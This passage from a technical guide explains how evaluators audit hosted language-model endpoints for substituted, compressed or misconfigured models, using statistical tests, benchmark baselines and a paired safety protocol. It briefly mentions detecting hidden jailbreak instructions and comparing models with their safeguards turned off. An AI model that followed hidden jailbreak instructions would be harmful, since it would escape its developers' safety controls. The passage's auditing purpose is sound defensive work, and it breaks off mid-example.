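The null hypothesis is that each possible answer is as likely from one system as from the other. A false alarm occurs when the test rejects this hypothesis although it is true, and evaluators usually cap that risk at 5% or 1%. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference.

### A test based on distance

No evaluator can list all possible answers, so Gao and colleagues measure how far apart two sets of sampled answers are. Their test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy and works as follows:

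1. Send the same prompts to the reference and the endpoint, with the same settings, and collect several answers to each prompt from both.
2. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character or token.
3. Average these counts for pairs within the reference's answers (A), pairs within the endpoint's answers (B), and pairs with one answer from each (C).
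4. Calculate the distance A + B − 2C.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If few shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, reject the null hypothesis.

Suppose that two answers from the reference match at 20 positions on average, two answers from the endpoint match at 22, and one answer from each system match at 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both systems ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

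Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, it had a median power of 77.4% to detect versions that were compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

They then tested 31 endpoints that nine hosts offered for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They ran Meta's published weights at both of those precisions and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both, with the false-alarm risk set at 1%. Eleven endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was, although that does not prove Perplexity had swapped the model. Liang co-founded Together AI, a tested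 host whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no host knew the results before publication.

An endpoint can fail the test without giving worse answers. On a programming benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between an endpoint's distance from another system and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). Trivial differences can also trigger the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that it flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

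*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same method to the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes. Two choices match only if they respond to the same type of request and select the same option. For a deployer's product that searches the web or runs code, comparing tool choices may be closer to what users care about.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues wanted a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, because a host could notice someone sending the same prompt ten times and treat those requests specially. Their test requires a copy of the model that the evaluator can run, so it works only for models with published weights. The steps are:

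1. Collect one answer to each of 100 ordinary prompts from the endpoint, and 100 answers to each prompt from the local copy.
2. Score every answer by how unusual its words are for the model. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear.
3. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
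4. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using a standard statistic called the Cramér–von Mises test.

The fraction for prompt i is

rᵢ = (number of lower local scores + Uᵢ × number of equal local scores) / 100,

where Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 37 local answers and equals two others, and Uᵢ is 0.5, the fraction is (37 + 1)/100 = 0.38. When both systems run the same model, the endpoint's answer is just one more draw from the same pool and is equally likely to land anywhere. If the endpoint runs a compressed copy that picks unusual words more often, the fractions will bunch up near 1.

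Zhu and colleagues compared their rank-based test with the distance-based one by varying the share of answers that came from an altered model and averaging each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. Against a four-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, the rank-based test averaged 39% and the distance-based test 21%. Both averaged about 5% against the eight-bit copy, no better than chance. The rank-based test detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules much more easily, with averages between 86% and 90%. An evaluator can thus expect it to detect a hidden jailbreak but not mild compression.

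*DiFR* (2025) notes that both tests check whether answers fit the reference's distribution and do not reproduce the random draws behind a particular answer. They provide evidence about an endpoint's answers as a group but cannot show which model wrote any one of them.

### Allowing for legitimate settings

These tests can flag a difference when an honest host has only used a different temperature or added a short default instruction. An evaluator checking whether the whole service is identical should count this as a real difference, but the result is misleading for someone checking whether the host has swapped the model.

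*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing the hypothesis that the endpoint behaves like the model under at least one of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. This is a composite null hypothesis, whereas a simple one would specify a single configuration. The configurations include different temperatures and precisions, a default system prompt, and penalties that discourage the model from repeating itself. The test can reject the hypothesis only if none of them explains the answers well enough.

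The test relies on a difference in how the two kinds of change affect a batch of answers. A new temperature makes all of them a little more or less surprising to the claimed model, whereas a host that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model adds a few answers that are very surprising and leaves the rest alone. For each answer, the evaluator computes

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

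where the surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives it, added up over the answer. The evaluator then finds the single temperature at which the z scores in the batch balance out around zero, which absorbs most of the effect of the host's settings. Finally, the evaluator counts the answers with a z score above 3. Simulated audits of every legitimate configuration show how many such answers an honest host might produce, and the strictest case sets the limit. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven out of 200.

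The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers treated as honest. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In long answers at default settings, it detected one close relative, the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform, no more than 7% of the time, even when that substitute answered a quarter of the requests.

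The researchers recalibrated the two earlier tests to allow for the same configurations, and both had zero power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. This may be partly because the distance-based test got only two answers per prompt instead of ten. But in a separate check with ten answers per prompt, it still failed to detect either of two substitutes at substitution rates of up to 25%. A test that tolerates more variation from legitimate configurations will usually miss more substitutions too, but *API-TAIL* seems to lose less power than the others.

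The choice of configurations can decide the result. Qwen's developer applies one of these penalties, a presence penalty of about 1.5, on its own endpoint. When the researchers left penalties out of the set of configurations, the test wrongly flagged that official endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers. An evaluator who used a bare copy of the weights as the standard could wrongly accuse the developer of not serving its own model.

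### Measuring the reference's own variation

An evaluator cannot run a local copy of a model whose weights are private, so *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the official endpoint as the reference and measures how consistent that endpoint is with itself. The questions are about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the model knows, where it tends to repeat the same answer but other models give different ones. A wrong answer works as well as a correct one if the model reliably repeats it.

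The evaluator generates questions through the official endpoint, keeps those that get a consistent answer under several settings, and records the answers. The evaluator then asks that endpoint the questions again and counts the mismatches. Because that count could be low by luck, Fang and colleagues replace the observed mismatch rate with its upper 99% confidence bound, p₀. Finally, the evaluator asks the suspect endpoint the same questions. If k of its n usable answers differ from the recorded answers, the evaluator calculates the probability of at least k mismatches when the true rate is p₀, and flags the endpoint if that probability is below 5%.

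Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own recorded answers on about three of 224 questions (1.3%), which gives an upper bound of about 4.4% on its mismatch rate. The test would flag a suspect endpoint only if it had at least 16 mismatches on the same number of questions, or about 7%. This higher threshold makes the test less likely to flag honest hosts, but a small amount of substitution could go undetected.

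In an experiment with 16 commercial endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a host and raised no false alarms in 16 trials. With only 16 trials, a true false-alarm rate as high as 17% would still produce none about one time in twenty. The test also raised no false alarms in 28 later trials on a larger group of models. Fang and colleagues then varied the role instructions, temperature and background documents across six set-ups. Their test raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while the distance-based test flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30. This is strong evidence against using the distance-based test on finished products to decide whether two companies run the same model, because the companies' instructions almost always differ.

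The researchers also tested resellers of model access. In a group of six platforms, they flagged seven of 28 endpoints, six of which were advertised as serving Claude models. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not proof that the reseller swapped the model.

### When only some calls go to another model

A host may send only part of its traffic to a different model, to save money or because of a fault like Anthropic's routing error. This is much harder to detect than a complete switch. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed copy of a large Llama model with answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, the distance-based test did no better than chance.

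A simple calculation shows how many calls an evaluator needs. Suppose that a certain telltale answer has a probability of 0.1 under the true model and 0.9 under a substitute, and that the host sends 10% of calls to the substitute. The telltale answer then appears at a rate of

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The evaluator has to distinguish 0.18 from 0.1. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of calls is

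n = (1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.18 × 0.82))² / (0.18 − 0.1)² ≈ 130.

Smaller shares need far more calls:

| Share of calls substituted | Rate of the telltale answer | Calls needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.30 | about 24 |
| 10% | 0.18 | about 130 |
| 5% | 0.14 | about 480 |
| 1% | 0.108 | about 11,300 |

Halving the share roughly quadruples the number of calls needed, because it halves the difference between the rates and the formula divides by the square of that difference. These figures assume that the evaluator already has a precise estimate of the true model's rate. If the evaluator has to estimate both rates from new calls, detecting a 10% share takes about 295 calls to each system.

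The example is also an easy case, since few questions separate two models as sharply as 0.1 from 0.9. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, as they might be for two releases of one model, a 10% share would raise the rate only from 0.40 to 0.42, and the evaluator would need about 4,700 calls. Combining many questions helps, which is one reason to prefer the tests described above to a single telltale answer.

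The calls also have to be independent. During Anthropic's routing error, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. An evaluator who made all 130 calls in one session might have seen only good answers or mostly bad ones. It is better to spread the calls over several accounts, days and times of day. Questions sent in the same request go to the same model, so Fang and colleagues count each group of up to ten as a single observation when they look for partial substitution. With two rounds of questions, the smallest substituted share that their method could detect with 95% power ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models.

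### What a passed test leaves open

If an endpoint passes, the evaluator can record that the test found no difference on those prompts on that date, though the test may have lacked the power to find one. Before relying on a pass, the evaluator should estimate the smallest substitution or change that the test would probably have caught, and log that figure with the result.

A pass also does not show that the two systems have the same filters. The prompts in these tests are mostly harmless, such as continuing a Wikipedia paragraph, so a filter that blocks dangerous requests may never act on them. To compare filters, an evaluator has to send requests that should trigger them.

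It also does not show that the instructions match. Fang and colleagues designed their test to ignore differences in instructions, and *API-TAIL* accepts a default system prompt as legitimate. However, *API-TAIL* flagged an endpoint that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so it accepts some instructions but not others. Its ability to detect reduced numerical precision also depends on answer length. Endpoints running four-bit copies passed almost every audit with short answers, but with long answers the test flagged some four-bit Gemma endpoints in up to half of audits. An evaluator should therefore test answers as long as those the product gives its users.

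A pass applies only to the version running at the time, and a host could update the model the next day under the same name. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever either log gains an entry, and at regular intervals in case a change goes unannounced. Repeating it just before and just after the main comparison is especially useful, because a difference between the two results would show that one of the systems changed in between.

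## Building a reference when no baseline was published

Knowing which model a deployer runs does not tell an evaluator how well that model should perform. A host that scores 22% on a test of tool use may have broken something, or the model may simply be bad at using tools. If nobody published a measurement taken under the same conditions, the evaluator needs a substitute for the missing baseline. There are four candidates, and they can lead to different verdicts on the same host:

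| Substitute | Cost | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator's own copy of published weights** | A server with about eight high-end GPUs, plus engineering time | The evaluator installed the model correctly | A faulty installation sets the standard too low |
| **The official endpoint** | The price of the requests | The developer runs the model properly and does not change it during the test | The developer may have a fault of its own, or add corrections that are not part of the model |
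| **The median of several hosts** | The price of the requests to every host | Most hosts serve the model properly | A fault that most hosts share becomes the standard |
| **The developer's published score** | Almost nothing | The evaluator can repeat the developer's test exactly | A different prompt or harness produces a gap that looks like the deployer's fault |

### Running a copy of the weights

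A reference deployment is a copy of the model that the evaluator runs under recorded settings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI models, used one for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran them on cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings.

CAISI still had to choose the precision. It ran an eight-bit version instead of the 16-bit one because, judging from a listing on OpenRouter, Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. If the listing was wrong, CAISI's reference was more compressed than the model Z.ai's customers use.

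To rule out mistakes, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. This check would probably reveal a badly broken installation but not a small loss in performance. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score of 91.4% has a standard error of two points, so compression that lowered the score by two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Omitting a prompt that Z.ai supplies had a larger effect, lowering GLM-5.2's scores on three other mathematics tests by 5–10%. An evaluator who left out that prompt would set the reference too low, and a host that used it would appear to outperform the original model.

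CAISI tested its own copy of the model without filters and warns that Z.ai's API and other hosts could produce different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. An unfiltered copy is a good reference for measuring how much protection a deployer's filters add, but it does not show how Z.ai's service would handle a harmful request.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and the hosts that serve them, applies this method to many hosts at once. On 4 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each endpoint preserves. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* specifies three tests, each a subset that favours the harder questions:

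| Test | What it measures | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Calling software tools correctly | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Hard academic reasoning | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning across several long documents | 25 | 10 |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the official weights on the company's own server, at the highest precision the developer recommends, and record the set-up.
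2. Run the three tests on this reference and on each host's endpoint.
3. Divide the endpoint's average score on each test by the reference's score.
4. Average the three ratios with equal weight, so that 100% means the endpoint matches the reference.
5. Calculate a 95% confidence interval that allows for variation in both the endpoint's runs and the reference's. If the interval includes 100%, the endpoint counts as matching.

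If T, R and L are the endpoint's scores for tool use, reasoning and long documents, and T₀, R₀ and L₀ are the reference's, then

index = 100 × (T/T₀ + R/R₀ + L/L₀) / 3.

Each endpoint has to complete 4,250 test attempts. The long-document questions contain about 100,000 tokens each, so that test alone sends about 25 million tokens. Those tokens would cost about $11 at the $0.43 per million that DeepSeek charged for input to its V4 Pro model in August 2026. Running the reference is the expensive part because each model in the first release ran on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

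The published record of each reference lists the hardware, the serving software and its version, the precision, the source of the weights and the main launch settings. These details matter because some of the names can later refer to something different. The record for GLM-5.2 gives a software package labeled "latest", which, like a model alias, may later point to a different build, so another evaluator would need the version number beside it, 0.5.13. Developers can also edit the folders that hold their weights on Hugging Face, a site where many of them publish models, so the exact revision is worth recording too.

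Artificial Analysis uses the temperature the developer recommends, the highest reasoning effort the endpoint supports, and the longest input and output it accepts. A host with a low output limit loses points for it. The index therefore measures performance under the same rules for settings, rather than whether a host serves the model faithfully.

### What the index found for each model

Three provider pages give scores by host: Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* and its *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, both as of 5 August 2026, and its *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, as of 25 October. The medians below follow from those scores:

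| Model | Outside endpoints with a score | Range | Median | Developer's own endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 73–100% | 98% | No score |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 70–101% | 92% | Not listed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 97–104% | 101% | 107% |

For GLM-5.2, the main problem was low output limits, which cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning. The endpoints with the lowest limits scored half the reference score or less on the reasoning test. Four-bit compression alone does not explain the low scores. DeepInfra and Nebius both serve the model at four-bit precision, but DeepInfra had the lowest index score, at 73%, while Nebius scored 100%.

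On a tool-calling test of gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22%, against 37% for the reference, because hosts extract and format tool calls differently. Some endpoints also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested effort. Of DeepInfra's two endpoints for this model, the faster scored 84% and the slower 97%. An evaluator should therefore name the endpoint as well as the company.

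Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it. Chance could explain part of that lead. DeepSeek may also run the model better than the public instructions describe, which would make the reference from Artificial Analysis's copy slightly too low.

The composite can hide where a fault lies. Suppose that an endpoint scores 22% instead of 37% on tool calling and matches the reference on the other two tests. Its tool-calling ratio is 22/37, or 59%, and the index is

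(59 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 86%.

An endpoint that lost 14% on every test would also score 86%. A company building an agent that constantly calls tools should avoid the first endpoint, but one that only summarises documents could use it without trouble. Artificial Analysis calculates the ratio for each test as well as the composite, so a customer should look at the test closest to the intended use. Artificial Analysis also publishes a chart for GLM-5.3-Flash that includes only endpoints with an index of at least 90%, but an endpoint could lose 30% of its accuracy on one test and still be included.

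Token counts are an easily obtained first clue to why an endpoint scores below the reference. Endpoints that do so generally generate fewer tokens per task, and the lowest-scoring ones generated about half as many as the reference. This is a reason to check output limits and reasoning settings before investigating the weights.

### What the confidence interval covers

Half the width of a 95% confidence interval for one test is

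t × s / √n,

where n is the number of repeats, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that allows for the difficulty of estimating s from few repeats. With ten repeats t is 2.26, but with three it is 4.30. For the same variation between repeats, three repeats give a half-width of 4.30/√3 = 2.48 standard deviations and ten give 2.26/√10 = 0.71. The interval is thus about 3.5 times as wide with three repeats.

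If tool-calling scores have a standard deviation of one point, the endpoint's average is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, or 6.7% of the reference's 37%. If the reference's three runs vary as much, the ratio is uncertain by about 9.5%. Tool calling makes up a third of the index, so this adds a little over three points to the index's uncertainty. The drop from 37% to 22% would still be clear, but a host that lost 5% of its tool-calling accuracy would lose less than two points on the index and could easily count as matching the reference.

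Repeated runs only measure how much the results vary on the same questions. Ten runs of the long-document test produce 250 answers, but to only 25 questions. If a host cuts off long inputs and this spoils five of those questions, every run will show about the same loss, so the interval will be narrow. Another set of 25 questions might have included one such question or ten. The interval indicates how much the score might change if Artificial Analysis ran the same questions again, and a customer with longer documents could see a much larger loss. Comparing the two systems question by question, and treating the questions as a sample, gives a better idea of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

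Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 on 9 November 2026 and called it a minor upgrade. The update narrows the intervals for the long-document test and adds two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open. Repeating the same questions more times would be enough to narrow an interval, but only adding questions would reduce the uncertainty about performance on other documents. Anyone comparing scores from versions 1.0 and 1.1 should first check that both used the same questions.

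Two of the company's rules may favour hosts slightly. If it has several runs from the same date, it uses the one with the fewest failed tasks, so an unreliable host can look more reliable than its users find it. It also reruns the tests when a host asks and displays the latest result, and hosts have more reason to ask after an unlucky score than a lucky one.

The results also go out of date quickly. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier comparison in which Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics test 32 times on each host of gpt-oss-120b. On 15 August 2025, Microsoft Azure's median score was 80%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of its serving software, which ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used medium. By 20 August, after a fix, Azure scored 93.3%, level with the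 best hosts.

A published reference can also disappear, so saved copies should include its settings as well as its scores. By 27 November 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed the model as deprecated and no longer displayed accuracy scores.

### Taking the official endpoint as the standard

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, publishes tests that compare other hosts with its own endpoint. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends 4,000 requests in which the model can either answer in text or call a tool. It checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the model on Moonshot's endpoint, and whether each call follows the format the request specifies.

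The test summarises agreement in a figure called F1. Precision, P, is the share of the host's tool calls that fall on requests where the official endpoint also called a tool. Recall, R, is the share of the official endpoint's tool calls that the host matched. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A host that calls tools too eagerly has low precision, and one that calls them too rarely has low recall. Either lowers F1.

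With its K2.6 model, Moonshot released a broader set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark scores reported by users of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, came from wrong sampling settings. The verifier therefore first checks that the host enforces the required parameters, and runs the other tests only if the host passes. These cover reading images, long mathematical answers and tool calls. Moonshot includes the long answers because short tests can miss damage from compression. It also has a coding test but has not released it because it depends on a special environment. Hosts are expected to match the official endpoint's score on AIME 2025, which averaged 98.4% over 32 attempts. The full set took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours.

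vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly correct weights can perform in a faulty set-up. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models. A contributor ran the September version of Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0 and tried to match Moonshot's official endpoint, which had made 1,286 tool calls on the test, all of them valid. The copy made 248 calls, of which 218 were valid.

The contributor found three faults:

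- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only those options that a model's files explicitly declare, and Kimi's files had not declared this one. The contributor discovered this by assembling the full prompt by hand and sending it to a lower-level interface, which removed most of the failures.
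- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. Kimi's template expected plain text and inserted the list's computer code into the prompt.
- The code that extracts tool calls required an exact form of identifier. When the model wrote a slightly different one, vLLM discarded the whole call.

Moonshot corrected its template files and the contributor proposed changes to vLLM, but nobody changed the weights. The number of valid calls rose to 1,007 by one count in the article and 971 by another. If an evaluator had used the original installation as the reference, a host that served the model properly would have appeared to make almost six times as many valid tool calls as the model itself.

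After the fixes, precision was 82%, recall 85% and F1 84%. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how well two runs of the official endpoint agree with each other. If their F1 was also about 84%, the copy would agree with the official endpoint about as well as a second official run does. An evaluator should send the requests to the official endpoint twice and use the agreement between those runs as the target.

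About a quarter of the repaired copy's tool calls were still invalid, partly because the model sometimes called tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's endpoint prevents this with the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the listed tools. The endpoint also renames the identifiers of earlier tool calls to the form the model expects. Moonshot's perfect record therefore depends partly on software around the model, and a host without that software may produce invalid calls even if it runs the exact weights.

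The choice of standard can also determine whether good hosts appear to fall short. DeepSeek's endpoint scored 107% of Artificial Analysis's reference, and the eight other hosts scored between 97% and 104%. If DeepSeek's endpoint were the standard, those eight hosts would score between 91% and 97%.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to the same models as the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the test as a way to choose between providers, then links to the official API with the claim that it gives a major boost in tool calling. Moonshot also appears to want hosts to do well, since it published most of the tests, promises hosts early access to new models, and helped repair vLLM, which its competitors use. Outsiders can rerun the published tests, so outright misreporting would be risky. Bias is more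 likely to come from the choice of tests, since a developer can pick those on which its own software does best, and it treats its own decisions about when to call a tool as correct. An independent evaluator can reduce this problem by adding tasks with known answers, which the official endpoint can also get wrong.

### Using the median of several hosts

Using the median of several hosts as the reference avoids relying on any one company. Artificial Analysis does this for speed when a developer has no API of its own, as with Meta's Llama models. A few very bad results also have little effect on the median. In the comparison of 15 August 2025, CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7%, but the median of the eleven hosts was 93.3%, equal to the best score.

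A year later, the median would have been a worse guide for the same model. The hosts of gpt-oss-120b had a median of 92% on the Endpoint Accuracy Index. An evaluator with no reference deployment, using that median as the standard, would give a perfect score to a host that had lost 8% of the model's accuracy. Amazon Bedrock, which roughly matched the reference at 101%, would score 110% and look suspiciously good. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median would have been within two points of the reference, but the evaluator could not have known in advance whether a given model's median was that close.

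Hosts can share faults because many of them use the same serving software, and adding more hosts does not help if they all have the same fault. Willison believed that most of the top-scoring hosts in 2025 were running the latest version of vLLM. If most had instead been slow to upgrade, as Azure was, the median score would have been that of a model running at medium effort.

The median also depends on which hosts can run the test. Li and colleagues studied hosted open-weight models between October and December 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that routes requests among hosts. The same model's maximum input length could vary by host, so a long-document test may exclude some hosts or count them as failures. Of the 18 hosts whose interfaces they tested, an average of 12.2 per model accepted requests in OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 accepted them in Anthropic's. A median from requests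 in Anthropic's format would often come from three or four hosts.

Li and colleagues found hosts that returned empty answers or error messages in responses marked as successful. A harness that relies only on the status code would mark these as wrong answers, so the median would reflect the hosts' outages as well as the model's mistakes.

Response times also changed between the first and last weeks of observation, and several models took less time to begin answering, so an evaluator should collect results from all the hosts in the same period. Li and colleagues do not claim that the hosts gave equally good answers. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ, and they disclose this conflict. Their evidence supports treating hosts as different services, but it cannot show that the typical host serves a model well.

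### Relying on the developer's published score

Epoch AI checked whether developers' published scores are accurate by comparing them with its own results on GPQA-Diamond. It chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. For each one, it divided the difference between the scores by the standard error of its own result:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Standard error |
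|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their results systematically.

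This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test, but it could have missed small ones. A difference counted only if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time by chance, so it does not establish a bias. Epoch AI notes that it tested one model per developer and that the result may not apply to other benchmarks.

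An honestly reported score can still be a bad baseline. The published GPQA-Diamond score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings and notes that evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature. If an evaluator had tested a deployer's endpoint with Epoch AI's set-up and used the published 65% as the baseline, the deployer would have seemed to lose ten points even if it ran the model perfectly.

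The risk is greater when the model uses tools to work through a task. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its instructions, harness and token limits differ. Before using a published score, an evaluator should try to reproduce it on the official endpoint or a reference deployment, using the harness chosen for testing the deployer. If the result doesn't match the published score, the evaluator's own score is the better baseline because it comes from the same harness as the deployer's score.

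### What remains possible with closed weights

CAISI could not run its own copies of closed-weight models, so it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. The median across hosts is also usually a weak reference for closed models, because few companies host each one and a fault can spread from the developer to all of them. For example, Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 also affected some requests on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

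This leaves the official endpoint as the main reference. The evaluator can judge whether a gap between the deployer's results and the developer's is unusual by comparing it with the official endpoint's own variation, as Fang and colleagues do. On tasks with known answers, the evaluator can also tell which system does better. But if the deployer's system does worse, the evaluator has no independent copy that could show whether the weights, the serving software or a hidden instruction is responsible.

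A developer can help by giving an evaluator access to a version without filters. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, and its safeguard tests on the configurations available to the public. Running the same harmful requests on both versions would show how much the developer's filters contribute. An evaluator could then compare a deployer's product with both versions and estimate whether the deployer's own filters make up for any developer filters the product lacks.

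An evaluator can detect some faults from the deployer's responses alone, such as an answer that is empty or cut off, or a call to a tool that was not in the request. Sending requests at different output limits or reasoning efforts can also reveal that a host ignores those settings. These checks cost little and work equally well on open and closed models, so it makes sense to run them before paying for thousands of requests to a second endpoint.

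## Running both systems at once and analysing the difference

An evaluator who can test both systems today can compare them without a reference deployment or an earlier measurement. If both systems receive the same requests at the same time, each serves as the baseline for the other. Statisticians call this a paired test because the evaluator compares the two answers to each request before combining the results.

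### The protocol

1. Before sending any requests, fix the items, the scoring rule, the equivalence margin (the largest difference that will count as unimportant), the number of days and the analysis. Save the plan with a date.
2. Send each item to both systems within about a minute. Shuffle the items, and decide at random which system gets each one first.
3. Repeat the test on several days and at different times of day.
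4. For every request, log the time, the model name in the response and the outcome. Record errors, platform blocks and cut-off answers separately from refusals and ordinary answers.
5. Remove anything that reveals which system wrote an answer, mix the two sets together, and have one judge score them all under the same instructions.
6. Count the items on which the systems disagree, and analyse those counts as planned.

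The plan comes first because small choices in the analysis can change the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how six models' safety scores changed inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. The study's public plan listed 29 choices that an analyst could reasonably make in more than one way. One was how to score an answer when the software could not tell which option the model had picked. In a scaffold called ReAct, where the model reasons and can use simple tools before answering, Gemini 3 Pro's score on multiple-choice tests fell by 1.6 points if such answers counted as unsafe and rose by 0.6 points if the analysis left them out. An evaluator who saw both figures before choosing a rule could pick the rule that gave the more convenient result.

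A registered plan helps readers find mistakes, though it does not prevent them. Gringras set the output limit too low for the scaffolded runs, and one set of items registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) turned out to test factual knowledge. The paper reports both departures from the plan.

The two requests go out close together so that, if a company updates its system at noon, both systems will have answered the same items before the update and the same items after it. The order is random because a system that always went second might hit a shared rate limit more often.

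Evaluators can use the log to detect when the wrong model answered. Gringras discarded 2,000 responses because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Whether a block or an error counts as a failure depends on the question being studied, but the rule for retries must be the same on both sides. Missing answers can bias the comparison because the requests that cause errors may not be typical. If ten of 300 answers are missing from one side, the evaluator can score all ten as safe and then all ten as harmful. The two results differ by 3.3 percentage points, and the result with complete data would lie between them.

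Blind scoring stops the judge from favouring a company, though a distinctive writing style may still reveal which system wrote an answer. The judge is usually a hosted model too, so it can change from week to week. Scoring both sets of answers together prevents such a change from affecting only one system. To check for drift, Gringras had the judge rescore 10,870 answers, and it gave 98.3% of them the same label.

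### Turning disagreements into a difference

Suppose that an evaluator sends 300 harmful requests to both systems and gets these invented results:

| | Deployer's answer safe | Deployer's answer harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's answer safe** | 246 | 24 |
| **Developer's answer harmful** | 9 | 21 |

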